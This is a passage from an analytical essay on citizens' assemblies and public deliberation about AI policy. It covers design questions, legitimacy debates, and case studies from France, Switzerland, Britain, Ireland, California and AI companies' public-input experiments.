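Averchenkova and colleagues also looked at which French proposals did well. The government was more responsive to detailed recommendations, and it preferred incentives to regulation. All the proposals came from the same members and went to the same president with the same promise attached, so none of those things can explain why some succeeded and others didn't. For the same reason, comparing them can't show whether the promise helped.

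It doesn't prove that detail causes success, either. Members may have found it easier to write detailed recommendations about things the government was already planning, because officials had figures ready. But Averchenkova and colleagues found that some of the recommendations had not been part of established political debate before the convention, so the government wasn't only choosing its own ideas.

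Comparing whole assemblies is much harder. Britain's 2020 climate assembly advised the six parliamentary committees that sponsored it. The French convention had the president's backing, about ten times the budget and far more press coverage, and any of these could explain its greater influence. Paris had the mayor's support, the written rules and the joint drafting all at once. Chwalisz lists them as success factors, which is a reasonable judgement from one case, but nobody can tell which of them Paris could have done without.

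A government could test fairly cheaply whether such commitments help. Suppose it accepts 40 recommendations and randomly assigns 20 of them a named owner and a public update every six months. If 14 of those are done after two years, compared with eight of the others, that would suggest the commitments help, and running the same trial with five or six assemblies would settle the question reasonably well. Until someone tries it, the case for the five commitments rests mostly on common sense, along with their low cost.

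### What an official can use

Imagine the official who opens the report on a Monday morning and finds this:

> The government should make sure that hospitals use AI safely.

The official agrees with it, writes "already under way", and goes on to the next one. Here is a version that is harder to wave through, with invented figures:

> By June 2028, the health ministry should require each of the 80 public hospitals to show, in a yearly drill, that it can treat emergency patients for 72 hours with its AI systems switched off. We estimate the cost at €500,000 per hospital, or €40 million a year. The ministry can do this under its existing power to set hospital standards. We assume a supplier might need three days to repair a serious fault. If suppliers can show that repairs take less than a day, a 24-hour drill would be enough.

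The official can now check whether the ministry has that power, ask the finance department about the €40 million, and put the drill in somebody's work plan. If the ministry rejects the recommendation, it has to say which part is wrong. The recommendation's last two sentences matter most on a subject like AI, because they let an official who reads the report in 2029 tell whether it still applies without guessing what the members would have thought. Expiry dates and triggers do the same for recommendations that depend on a future event.

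Members will rarely be able to estimate costs alone, so the economist who helped with the backcast should stay on while they draft. Officials can tell them which body holds which power. A recommendation outside the commissioning body's powers, such as the shelter places in Paris, can still be worth making if it is addressed to whoever holds those powers and asks the commissioning body only to press for it.

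Working this closely with officials can weaken an assembly's recommendations. Officials may call a proposal impossible when they just find it inconvenient, and an assembly that wants a high success rate can get one by asking for little. The French government's preference for incentives is a concern because much of what an assembly might want on advanced AI, such as licensing, is regulation. Members should write down what they want before officials join them, publish that version alongside the final one, and vote again on the result. The French convention did something like this when lawyers turned its proposals into 95 legal texts. Members could reject wording that went against their intentions, and they rejected five.

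### Authority over people who weren't there

Suppose an assembly votes 80 to 20 to ban a kind of AI system that millions of people use, and most of the country disagrees. Why should anyone outside the assembly accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the public has no good reason to follow a citizens' assembly's recommendations. The public didn't elect the members and can't vote them out, so following their recommendations would mean deferring blindly to people who heard evidence the public didn't. Lafont thinks the members' resemblance to the population doesn't justify this deference, because deliberation is supposed to change their minds. A retired bus driver who has spent four weekends questioning AI researchers no longer thinks what other retired bus drivers think. Members whose views have changed no longer speak for the people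 they resemble, and a poll would have done as well if their views had stayed the same.

Hélène Landemore, among others, has replied that elections have the same problem. Hardly anyone follows what a parliamentary committee hears, yet people live under the resulting laws. Elections also favour people with money, contacts and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve. If the public approves the use of lotteries through a law or referendum, assembly members have a kind of mandate, even though nobody voted for them by name.

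The French convention gives some support to Landemore's side. By June 2020, 74% of French people approved of its main proposals, though they rejected a lower speed limit on motorways. So most of the public could still accept the conclusions the members had reached. But this approval gave the members no extra authority. They would have had the same mandate if only 30% had approved, and Lafont's question would then have been much harder to answer.

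Lafont's objection seems to me right about binding power but mostly irrelevant to advice. An assembly that can demand a reasoned answer from a minister takes no power from people who weren't there, because parliament still decides and voters can still punish it. Lafont herself thinks assemblies can help show the public where its considered view might differ from current policy. The Irish sequence of an assembly followed by a referendum answers her objection better than any theory of lotteries when a choice would be very hard to reverse, such as permanently giving up some kind of AI or allowing one that nobody could switch off.

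The company executives who decide when there is no law are also unelected. That is a good reason for parliament to act, but it doesn't show that an assembly should act in parliament's place.

An assembly can also lose its authority if one side refuses to take part. Slugger O'Toole argues that unionists would have every reason to boycott a proposed assembly on Irish unity, because the bill behind it already assumed that unification was coming. Similarly, an assembly asked how a country can adopt AI faster might lose everyone who opposes faster adoption, and its report would then persuade only people who already agreed with it.

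### Who pays, and consultation for show

The French convention cost several million euros. The government that will receive the advice usually pays for the assembly, and a ministry that has spent a large sum on a report will find it embarrassing to ignore. But the ministry also controls the budget of a body that may criticise it. In Ireland, both houses of parliament create assemblies by resolution, and the assemblies operate independently of the government, although the prime minister's department provides administrative support, according to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). A charity can pay for an assembly without that conflict of interest, but then nobody in government owes the members a reply.

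Funding from an AI company is the hardest case, because many people will assume the company interfered even if it never does. If AI companies contribute at all, they should all pay a levy into a fund run by people they don't appoint. Any funder should hand over the whole budget before the first meeting, so that nobody can cut it off after an unwelcome draft.

Some governments hold consultations mainly for appearances. Members can test for this on the first morning by asking the minister which decision is still open and what could change it. A minister who has already settled the bill will struggle to answer. Other bad signs are a remit that leaves out the disputed part of the issue, or a promise to "take the report into account" with no date. A sincere minister may still lose an election before acting on the recommendations, which is a good reason to invite the opposition from the start,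 as Paris did.

### Standing and reconvened assemblies

A single report on AI soon goes out of date, but the commissioning body can call the same members back. The French members returned by video in February 2021 to judge the government's response. Returning members know what they meant by their recommendations and can resume work within weeks. But some will have dropped out, and others will have become campaigners. Members' views are also likely to shift, since the American voters drifted back towards their old opinions within about a year.

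A standing assembly avoids that by replacing people regularly. Suppose it has 90 members and replaces 30 every four months. Each person serves for a year, and at any moment at least 60 have been through the basic briefing. If a new AI system makes a recommendation obsolete in March, the assembly can revise it in April without sending 20,000 letters and holding a new lottery. The drawback is that lobbyists know where to find the members. One-year terms limit what a lobbyist can gain from any one member, but permanent staff and regular witnesses stay on and could gain more influence than any member.

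Paris based the design of its citizens' assembly on one from Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. FIDE's *The “Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris” as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy* describes a permanent body, drawn by lot, at the centre of other citizen processes that the authorities set up as needed. This design would suit AI rather well, because a small permanent group could follow the signposts, check on the government's progress, and call a full assembly when a trigger is reached or a new question comes up. This would cost much less than keeping 90 people in session.

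Permanence also makes an assembly harder to ignore. The Paris city council wrote the assembly's role into its rules, and assembly members have used their position to extend that role. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, the third group of 100 proposed 20 measures to give residents more say, including permanent assemblies in the city's districts, and the council adopted the text in 2025. Ville de Paris's (2025) framework for the district assemblies also gives their members a right to follow up on their work. The council can repeal these rules, but it would have to do so openly.

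### Who could receive recommendations on AI now

Ireland is probably the country closest to holding a national assembly on AI. Its parliamentary committee on AI called for one in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*), and again in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, who argued that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" and cited an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs.

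The government has been receptive but has not committed to an assembly. In a February debate, the junior minister Niamh Smyth called "a civic open discussion" on AI "a really good idea" (Oireachtas, 2026). Setting up an assembly would require a government decision and a resolution of each house.

The timing is also tight. Mondaq's *Oireachtas Joint Committee On Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations* reports that the committee has 24 months to finish its work. If those run from its first hearings, in June 2025, it will close in the middle of 2027, and recruiting members and holding an average assembly could easily take until then. The committee has asked to become permanent, which would allow it to receive the assembly's report. The proposed subject, "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", is also too broad, since it would cover everything from school tablets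 to superintelligence. Before the assembly starts, the committee could choose one decision that Ireland can make within EU law.

The United Nations now brings governments and others together in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it began designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

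The Dialogue can't license a system or fine a company, so an assembly that reports to it would depend on promises from individual governments. Commitments from five governments to answer the recommendations in writing, made before the members are chosen by lottery, would be worth more to the members than polite praise from all the others.

Most organisers will do better with a national ministry or parliamentary committee that must write a bill by a set date. They can start by asking the officials working on the bill which clause they are least sure about and when they need to settle it.

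## What assemblies on AI have done so far

Several assemblies and panels have discussed AI, but most dealt with AI in general or with systems already in use. The most ambitious attempt to address AI's uncertain future is a British national citizens' assembly, which the Odyssean Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, planned to conclude in November 2026. No recommendations or vote counts seemed to be public by early December, so for now people can judge only the assembly's design.

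### The Odyssean Process

The assembly is the first trial of the Odyssean Institute's method, which combines existing methods of expert foresight, modelling and public deliberation (*The Odyssean Process*, 2023).

The first step is expert foresight, in which a panel looks for trends and risks that policymakers have neglected and estimates how likely they are. The Odyssean Institute's *Exploring novel approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk through policy* sets out an early plan for a pilot in which the panel uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of structured expert elicitation. For the British assembly, experts on AI risk did their foresight exercises in February 2026.

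The choice of panel members probably matters more than the protocol. People who study AI risk for a living tend to think the risk is large, and a search for "experts on AI risk" could easily miss an economist who expects AI to spread slowly. An assembly whose panel lacked such people needed to hear from them as witnesses.

The second stage is modelling. In the 2023 design, modellers look for existing open-access models to save time, then use them to explore many possible futures and find policies that meet several goals at once. For the British assembly, the institute has described a simpler method, causal loop modelling of how risks affect one another.

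A causal loop model is a diagram. An arrow marked "+" means that when one thing rises, it pushes the next one up, and "−" means that it pushes the next one down. Here are two loops that a diagram about AI might contain:

- AI capability → (+) company profits → (+) investment → (+) AI capability
- AI capability → (+) serious incidents → (+) regulation → (−) investment → (+) AI capability

A loop amplifies a change if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, so the first loop makes growth in capability speed up. A loop with an odd number resists the change, so the second loop slows growth down.

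Assembly members can read and dispute such a diagram, which partly answers the objection that ordinary people can't check the institute's models. A member might ask why the diagram shows incidents leading to regulation when the last few didn't. But the diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger or faster. If new investment raises capability within six months, while an incident takes three years to produce a law, the investment loop will dominate for a long time. Members who need to know when to act still need numbers from another source.

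The institute was also still recruiting fellows to help with this modelling when it announced that the assembly was reaching its main phase. Members may therefore have had an unfinished model or none, and the eventual report should specify which they had.

Deliberation is the third stage. When a reader asked for an example in 2023, the institute described 100 citizens working through their values, possible solutions and the uncertainties, then using the modelling methods to turn these into plans. In a version it had discussed with Missions Publiques, an organisation that runs public consultations, members would first deliberate on their own, then help decide what to look for in the modelling, and only then see the experts' findings. The experts can still do their work months earlier, as they did in Britain, if the organisers hold back the findings until that point.

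Another reader asked how much each part of the process would improve decisions, and which parts an organiser could cut if time ran short. The institute replied that nobody had yet combined all three parts and that it wanted to test the combination. The British assembly can't answer the reader's question because its members get all three parts together, so even excellent recommendations wouldn't show whether the models had helped.

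The same reader doubted that assemblies suit catastrophic risks. The reader argued that abortion and same-sex marriage are moral questions, but that involving the public in British building decisions has produced poor results because neighbours notice the disruption more than the wider benefits. The institute replied that who counts as vulnerable and which risks are worth running are also moral questions. That is right, but it doesn't address the comparison to building. A better answer is that the people who turn up to oppose a housing estate mostly live next to it, and a lottery would pick few of them. The comparison would be a concern if an assembly on where to put a data centre drew all its members from the nearest village.

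Money may have been a constraint. The early plan budgeted about £12,000 for the expert panel and about £50,000 for the assembly, which is less than an average citizens' jury costs, though the 2026 budget may have been quite different. An organiser with £50,000 would do better with a good jury that has paid members and no model than with a national assembly that skimps on both.

The institute plans a documentary for early 2027 to spread the method beyond specialists. Its announcement does not name a ministry or parliamentary committee that has promised to respond to the recommendations. A film could draw attention to them, but it would not oblige officials to respond.

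### Forty people in Lausanne

The fullest public record of an assembly on AI comes from French-speaking Switzerland. The AI centre at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lottery, designed and ran the process.

According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers posted letters to 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 and over. The letters invited them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and to volunteer for the assembly. Of the 734 people who responded, 177 were willing and able to come for four days. The organisers selected 40 of them by weighted lottery, with targets for age, sex, education and political position.

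The lottery largely worked as intended, reducing the share of people with a university-level education. They made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers, but only 37.5% of the assembly. These percentages imply that about 17% of the graduates who volunteered got a seat, compared with about 28% of the other volunteers. The lottery did less to restore the share of people on the political right, who were 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the members who gave their position. Eight of the 40 members came from Jura, a canton whose population would have earned it one or two seats. The organisers attributed this to refusals, replacements and chance.

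The questionnaire had also asked what people thought of AI, and 37% felt positive about it, 30% neutral and 31% negative. The final report compares the members with the other volunteers on canton, education and politics, but not on attitudes to AI. The organisers already had the answers needed for that comparison, which would show whether the assembly had attracted enthusiasts.

The members met over two weekends, two weeks apart. On the first day they agreed rules for their discussions and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center. They then met two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, and identified eight groups of issues in workshops. On the third day they cut these to five. They then split into five groups, each of which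 wrote objectives for one issue. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them in plenary and voted where they disagreed, while staff edited the text on a large screen in front of everyone.

The list of speakers is the weakest part of the design. The main expert worked for the convener, and CH++ is a group that Salathé co-founded to bring more technical expertise into Swiss politics. The members later recommended secure long-term funding for AI research, and named EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped build, as example recipients.

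The members may well have wanted that anyway. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. But nobody can tell how far the members reached this view independently, and a government that would rather not pay can use that doubt as an excuse. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is good evidence that the staff behaved fairly during the assembly, but weak evidence that the programme was balanced, since people new to a subject can't easily notice which speakers are missing.

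The official total is 20 proposals, although the published text lists 19. The members want:

- a federal office for AI;
- a levy on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses;
- a label that certifies human-made work;
- an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards;
- a task force against cybercrime;
- more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person.

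A panel of AI experts would probably not have thought of the request about sports clubs, which follows from the members' concern for human contact. They deliberated without using AI, and in their preamble they urge people to keep human friends. But many of the other proposals are too vague for an official to act on. In one, the members ask society to "develop and adopt protective measures" for workers, but they give no date, cost or responsible office. The levy is more specific, but somebody would have to prove that AI caused the losses.

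The timetable explains much of this. Even if the plenary had taken four hours of the last day, 20 proposals would have had 12 minutes each.

The assembly also said little about advanced AI. In the survey, 63% of people were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were worried about job losses. In their preamble, the members call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far systems can make decisions by themselves. But none of the five issues covered this, and no proposal says what the limits should be or who would enforce them. Perhaps the members cared more about other things once they had talked, or perhaps the programme gave them little to work with. People need some picture of how they might lose control of AI before they can discuss it, but the programme included no scenarios, and Salathé's introduction covered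 the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs.

By the end, members reported a more favourable view of AI on average, and the shift was statistically significant. Being briefed by an AI centre for four days may have swayed them. They may also have feared AI less once they understood it, or four pleasant days in good company may have made them more positive in general.

The members present their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received", but nobody in government had promised to reply. The EPFL AI Center says it will share the results and look for ways to bring them into later debates. Switzerland offers a stronger route than most countries, because anyone who collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional change. If lawyers rewrote it, a proposal for a federal AI office could in principle go to such a vote without waiting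 for a minister to act.

### Panels that reported too late

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A smaller programme of public events, the AI Fringe, ran alongside it that week. Connected by Data, a campaign group, sent members of the public to the Fringe as the People's Panel on AI. Under the plan described in *People's Panel on AI* (Davies, 2023), the Sortition Foundation would choose 12 people at random to attend events, question experts and say what the priorities for governing AI should be.

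This was a cheap way to brief a panel, because the witnesses were already in town. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023) lists the Mozilla Foundation as the main funder, with help from two Cambridge research programmes and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The money paid for professional facilitators and an independent evaluator, which few panels of this size have. But the members had to learn from talks that the Fringe's organisers had planned for professionals. A panel of 12 is also very small. If 5% of the population hold a view, there is a 54% chance that nobody on the panel holds it.

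The panel's recommendations included a global governing body for AI, a British system of governance centred on citizens, efforts to raise awareness of AI, training for people whose work changes, and a continuing national conversation (Connected by Data, 2024). These were reasonable proposals after a week, but nobody who received them had the power to create a global body. The panel also presented them the day after the Bletchley Park summit ended. If the panel had met a month earlier, a minister could have taken the recommendations to the summit.

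Connected by Data did return to the recommendations in March 2024, at a session where panel members spoke and others discussed their proposals. The session was held under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Officials speak more freely under this rule, but no one can hold them to any promise they made there.

Belgium's panel on AI was bigger and had government backing, but its timing was no better. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and invited 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April. The EU's negotiators had already agreed the main points of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the panel was still meeting. The largest decision had been made, though the panel's advice could still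 influence how Europe applied the law, and perhaps later policy.

In both cases the organisers attached the panel to a big political event, presumably to attract attention. But officials have usually spent months before such an event agreeing what it will decide, so a panel that wants to influence a summit has to report while they are still drafting.

Ireland's 2024 jury on AI in health avoided that problem because no single event would settle its subject. IPPOSI, an alliance of patients' organisations, scientists and industry, convened the 24 members. Hospitals already use AI, so a doctor can show a jury what it does and a patient can describe their experience of it. The jury is therefore a good model for a local or professional body with one contained subject, but it offers little evidence of how people cope with systems that nobody has built.

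### Three governments in 2026

In September 2026, South Korea's Committee for Basic Society announced a deliberation that addresses the future more directly than most. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) reports that 200 citizens will discuss what a "basic society" should look like once AI has changed jobs, income, healthcare and welfare. Experts and representatives of the citizens will then continue the discussion.

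The question and the convener are both promising, because the subject depends on how fast AI develops and a state body is asking. The wording is less promising, because a committee that exists to promote a basic society is asking what form it should take without first asking whether people want one. Members who would prefer lower taxes and faster growth would have to reject the question's premise to give their view. The committee could fix this by telling members on the first day that they may reject it.

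AI was one of many subjects at the European Commission's latest citizens' panel. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and delivered 23 recommendations in November 2026. The panel also had to cover political transparency, social media, media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises. Adding AI to an existing agenda took few extra resources, but the subject got only a share of the three sessions. The Commission says the proposals will inform its work on "democratic resilience" but gives no date.

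The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) set out a two-phase exercise in May. In the first phase, any California resident could sign up, answer questions about AI at work and in the economy, and suggest what the government might do. In the second, a smaller group would discuss the ideas in live forums. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* adds that the forums would be online and facilitated, with members chosen by lottery from first-phase participants who wanted to continue.

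A lottery among people who have already signed up can make the selected group more balanced, but it can't include anyone who never heard of the website. The state also wanted the groups to reflect California's workforce, which leaves out pensioners and many carers and students, even though the subject wasn't only work.

More than 2,700 people took part in Engaged California's discussion of AI, according to its *What we heard*. The state asked mainly about jobs, but none of the three themes that drew the strongest support was about jobs. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists these themes as making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. A fixed questionnaire about employment would have missed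 them, which is an argument for asking open questions.

The total of 2,700 combines people who filled in a survey with people who discussed the results. Readers need separate counts to know how many Californians had heard an opposing view before giving their own. The themes also leave out trade-offs. Almost anyone would make a company pay for harm, but people would probably disagree about doing so if it meant that useful systems reached California a year later than Texas.

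The state says the recommendations will help guide policy, and places them alongside laws such as SB 53, which requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 was already in force when the exercise began, so it can't count as a result. An earlier round of Engaged California, after the Los Angeles fires, produced 19 recommendations, and a public record of what happened to each would be a better sign of how the state treats such advice. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, less than three months after the AI report came out, so the decision to act on it falls to a successor who didn't commission it.

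Taiwan's 2024 assembly on deepfake adverts still has the clearest result of any assembly on AI. A draft bill followed in about two months and a law in less than four. The assembly had a narrow question and a government that wanted an answer. It also dealt with a fraud that people were already suffering, which is much easier to legislate about than a system that may arrive in 2028 or 2045.

### Exercises run by AI companies

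AI companies have also consulted the public. These exercises are best considered separately, because the company chooses the question, receives the answer and decides what to do with it.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes.
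2. Researchers removed duplicates and off-topic statements, kept those with broad support, and reworded them as principles.
3. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own.
4. It compared the two.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version gave more weight to objectivity and to making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than the model trained on the other version, and did about as well at language and mathematics. There was therefore no measurable sign that the public's principles made the model worse, which is a common worry about involving the public in training.

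Anthropic took one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024, but it didn't adopt the public's constitution for Claude. That is a small result from 1,127 statements, although it is more than most of the assemblies above can show so far.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams to try out ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), by one of those teams, compares the developers of advanced AI with the companies behind web search and social media. Those companies' decisions affected almost every part of life, and people still argue about who should have made them. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments were not meant to bind it. It later set up a small team to work on public input, and in 2025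 it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Their views mostly matched OpenAI's existing rules, and the company changed some of the rules where they didn't.

In October 2023, Meta used Stanford's deliberative polling method for a forum on generative AI, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Participants received briefing papers and could question experts. Stanford later worked with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, on a forum about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. When rivals share a forum, no single company can choose all the questions, but they can still agree to leave out a question that none of them wants answered.

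One complaint about these exercises is that participants lacked the context to know what they were deciding. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's experiment, which offered no witnesses and no discussion. Someone could vote for "the AI should be as helpful as possible" without realising that a model trained on that sentence might help a stranger pick a lock. Supporters can reply that participants were stating values, which takes no technical knowledge, and that the company could later test how the model behaved. But the participants never saw those tests, so they couldn't object if the model did something they hadn't meant. A second round that let the same people try the model and revise their statements would have solved most of the problem. The complaint is weaker against the Stanford forums, which did brief participants.

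The other complaint, that the companies kept control, is harder to answer. All three exercises covered how AI should behave, but not whether companies should build more capable systems or how quickly. Many people want that question addressed. According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the American government to back an international slowdown.

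Rose, who works at IBM and has held governance jobs at other technology companies, argues that consulting the public would bring AI closer to what society expects, ease people's anxiety and boost adoption. The first aim is good, but the last shows why outsiders are wary, since a company that wanted to boost adoption would have no use for an assembly that might recommend slowing it.

The companies have changed their rules in response to the public at least twice, though no law required them to ask anyone. Frazier calls the documents that guide models' behaviour "very effective", so even a small change to one can reach hundreds of millions of conversations. A company-run exercise is therefore a sensible way to find out how people want a chatbot to treat them, but somebody else should choose the question when the answer could cost the company money or slow it down.

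### How the cases compare

"None reported" in this table means that the organisers' main accounts mention no such method. The organisers may have used methods they didn't describe.

| Case | Scenarios | Backcasting | Conditional recommendations | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssean Institute, UK, 2026 | Expert foresight and modelling | None reported | Part of the method, but no results yet | None reported |
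| EPFL and Geneva, 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None |
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Engaged California, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | To review the ideas, with no date |
| EU panel on democracy, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | To inform the Commission's work, with no date |
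| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | None | None | None | None, though it adopted one principle |
| Global AI Dialogues, 2024 | One "what if" question per group | Partly: measures to reach a future that the group wanted | None reported | None reported |

Most cells in the table are empty. The Global AI Dialogues come closest to filling the first two columns, but they didn't choose their participants by lottery. No listed case combined selection by lottery, several future scenarios, a backcasting exercise and a minister who had agreed to respond.

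Hardly anyone has tried these methods on AI, so there is too little evidence to tell whether they work there or whether their absence explains the weak results. The Swiss assembly had no scenarios and no promised response, but it also had only four days and a convener with no power to act on its proposals. Any of these could explain why nothing has come of the proposals yet, and the assembly's report is less than a year old.

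More cases would be of limited help. Suppose two of the next eight assemblies on AI use backcasting, and only those two see their proposals become law. If backcasting made no difference, and exactly two of the eight were going to succeed, the chance that they would be those two is 1 in 28. Even such a low chance wouldn't show that backcasting caused the success, because a minister who pays for two extra days of it is probably keener than other ministers to hear the answer, and that could be why the proposals became law.

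The cases also can't show how deliberation affected the members, because none of the assemblies had a control group. Stanford's polls usually do. An assembly can get something similar with little effort by surveying the volunteers it didn't select. The Swiss organisers had 177 willing participants for 40 seats. If they had emailed the exit questionnaire to the other 137 at the end of November, they would know whether the members had become more favourable to AI because of the assembly or because of something in the news that month.
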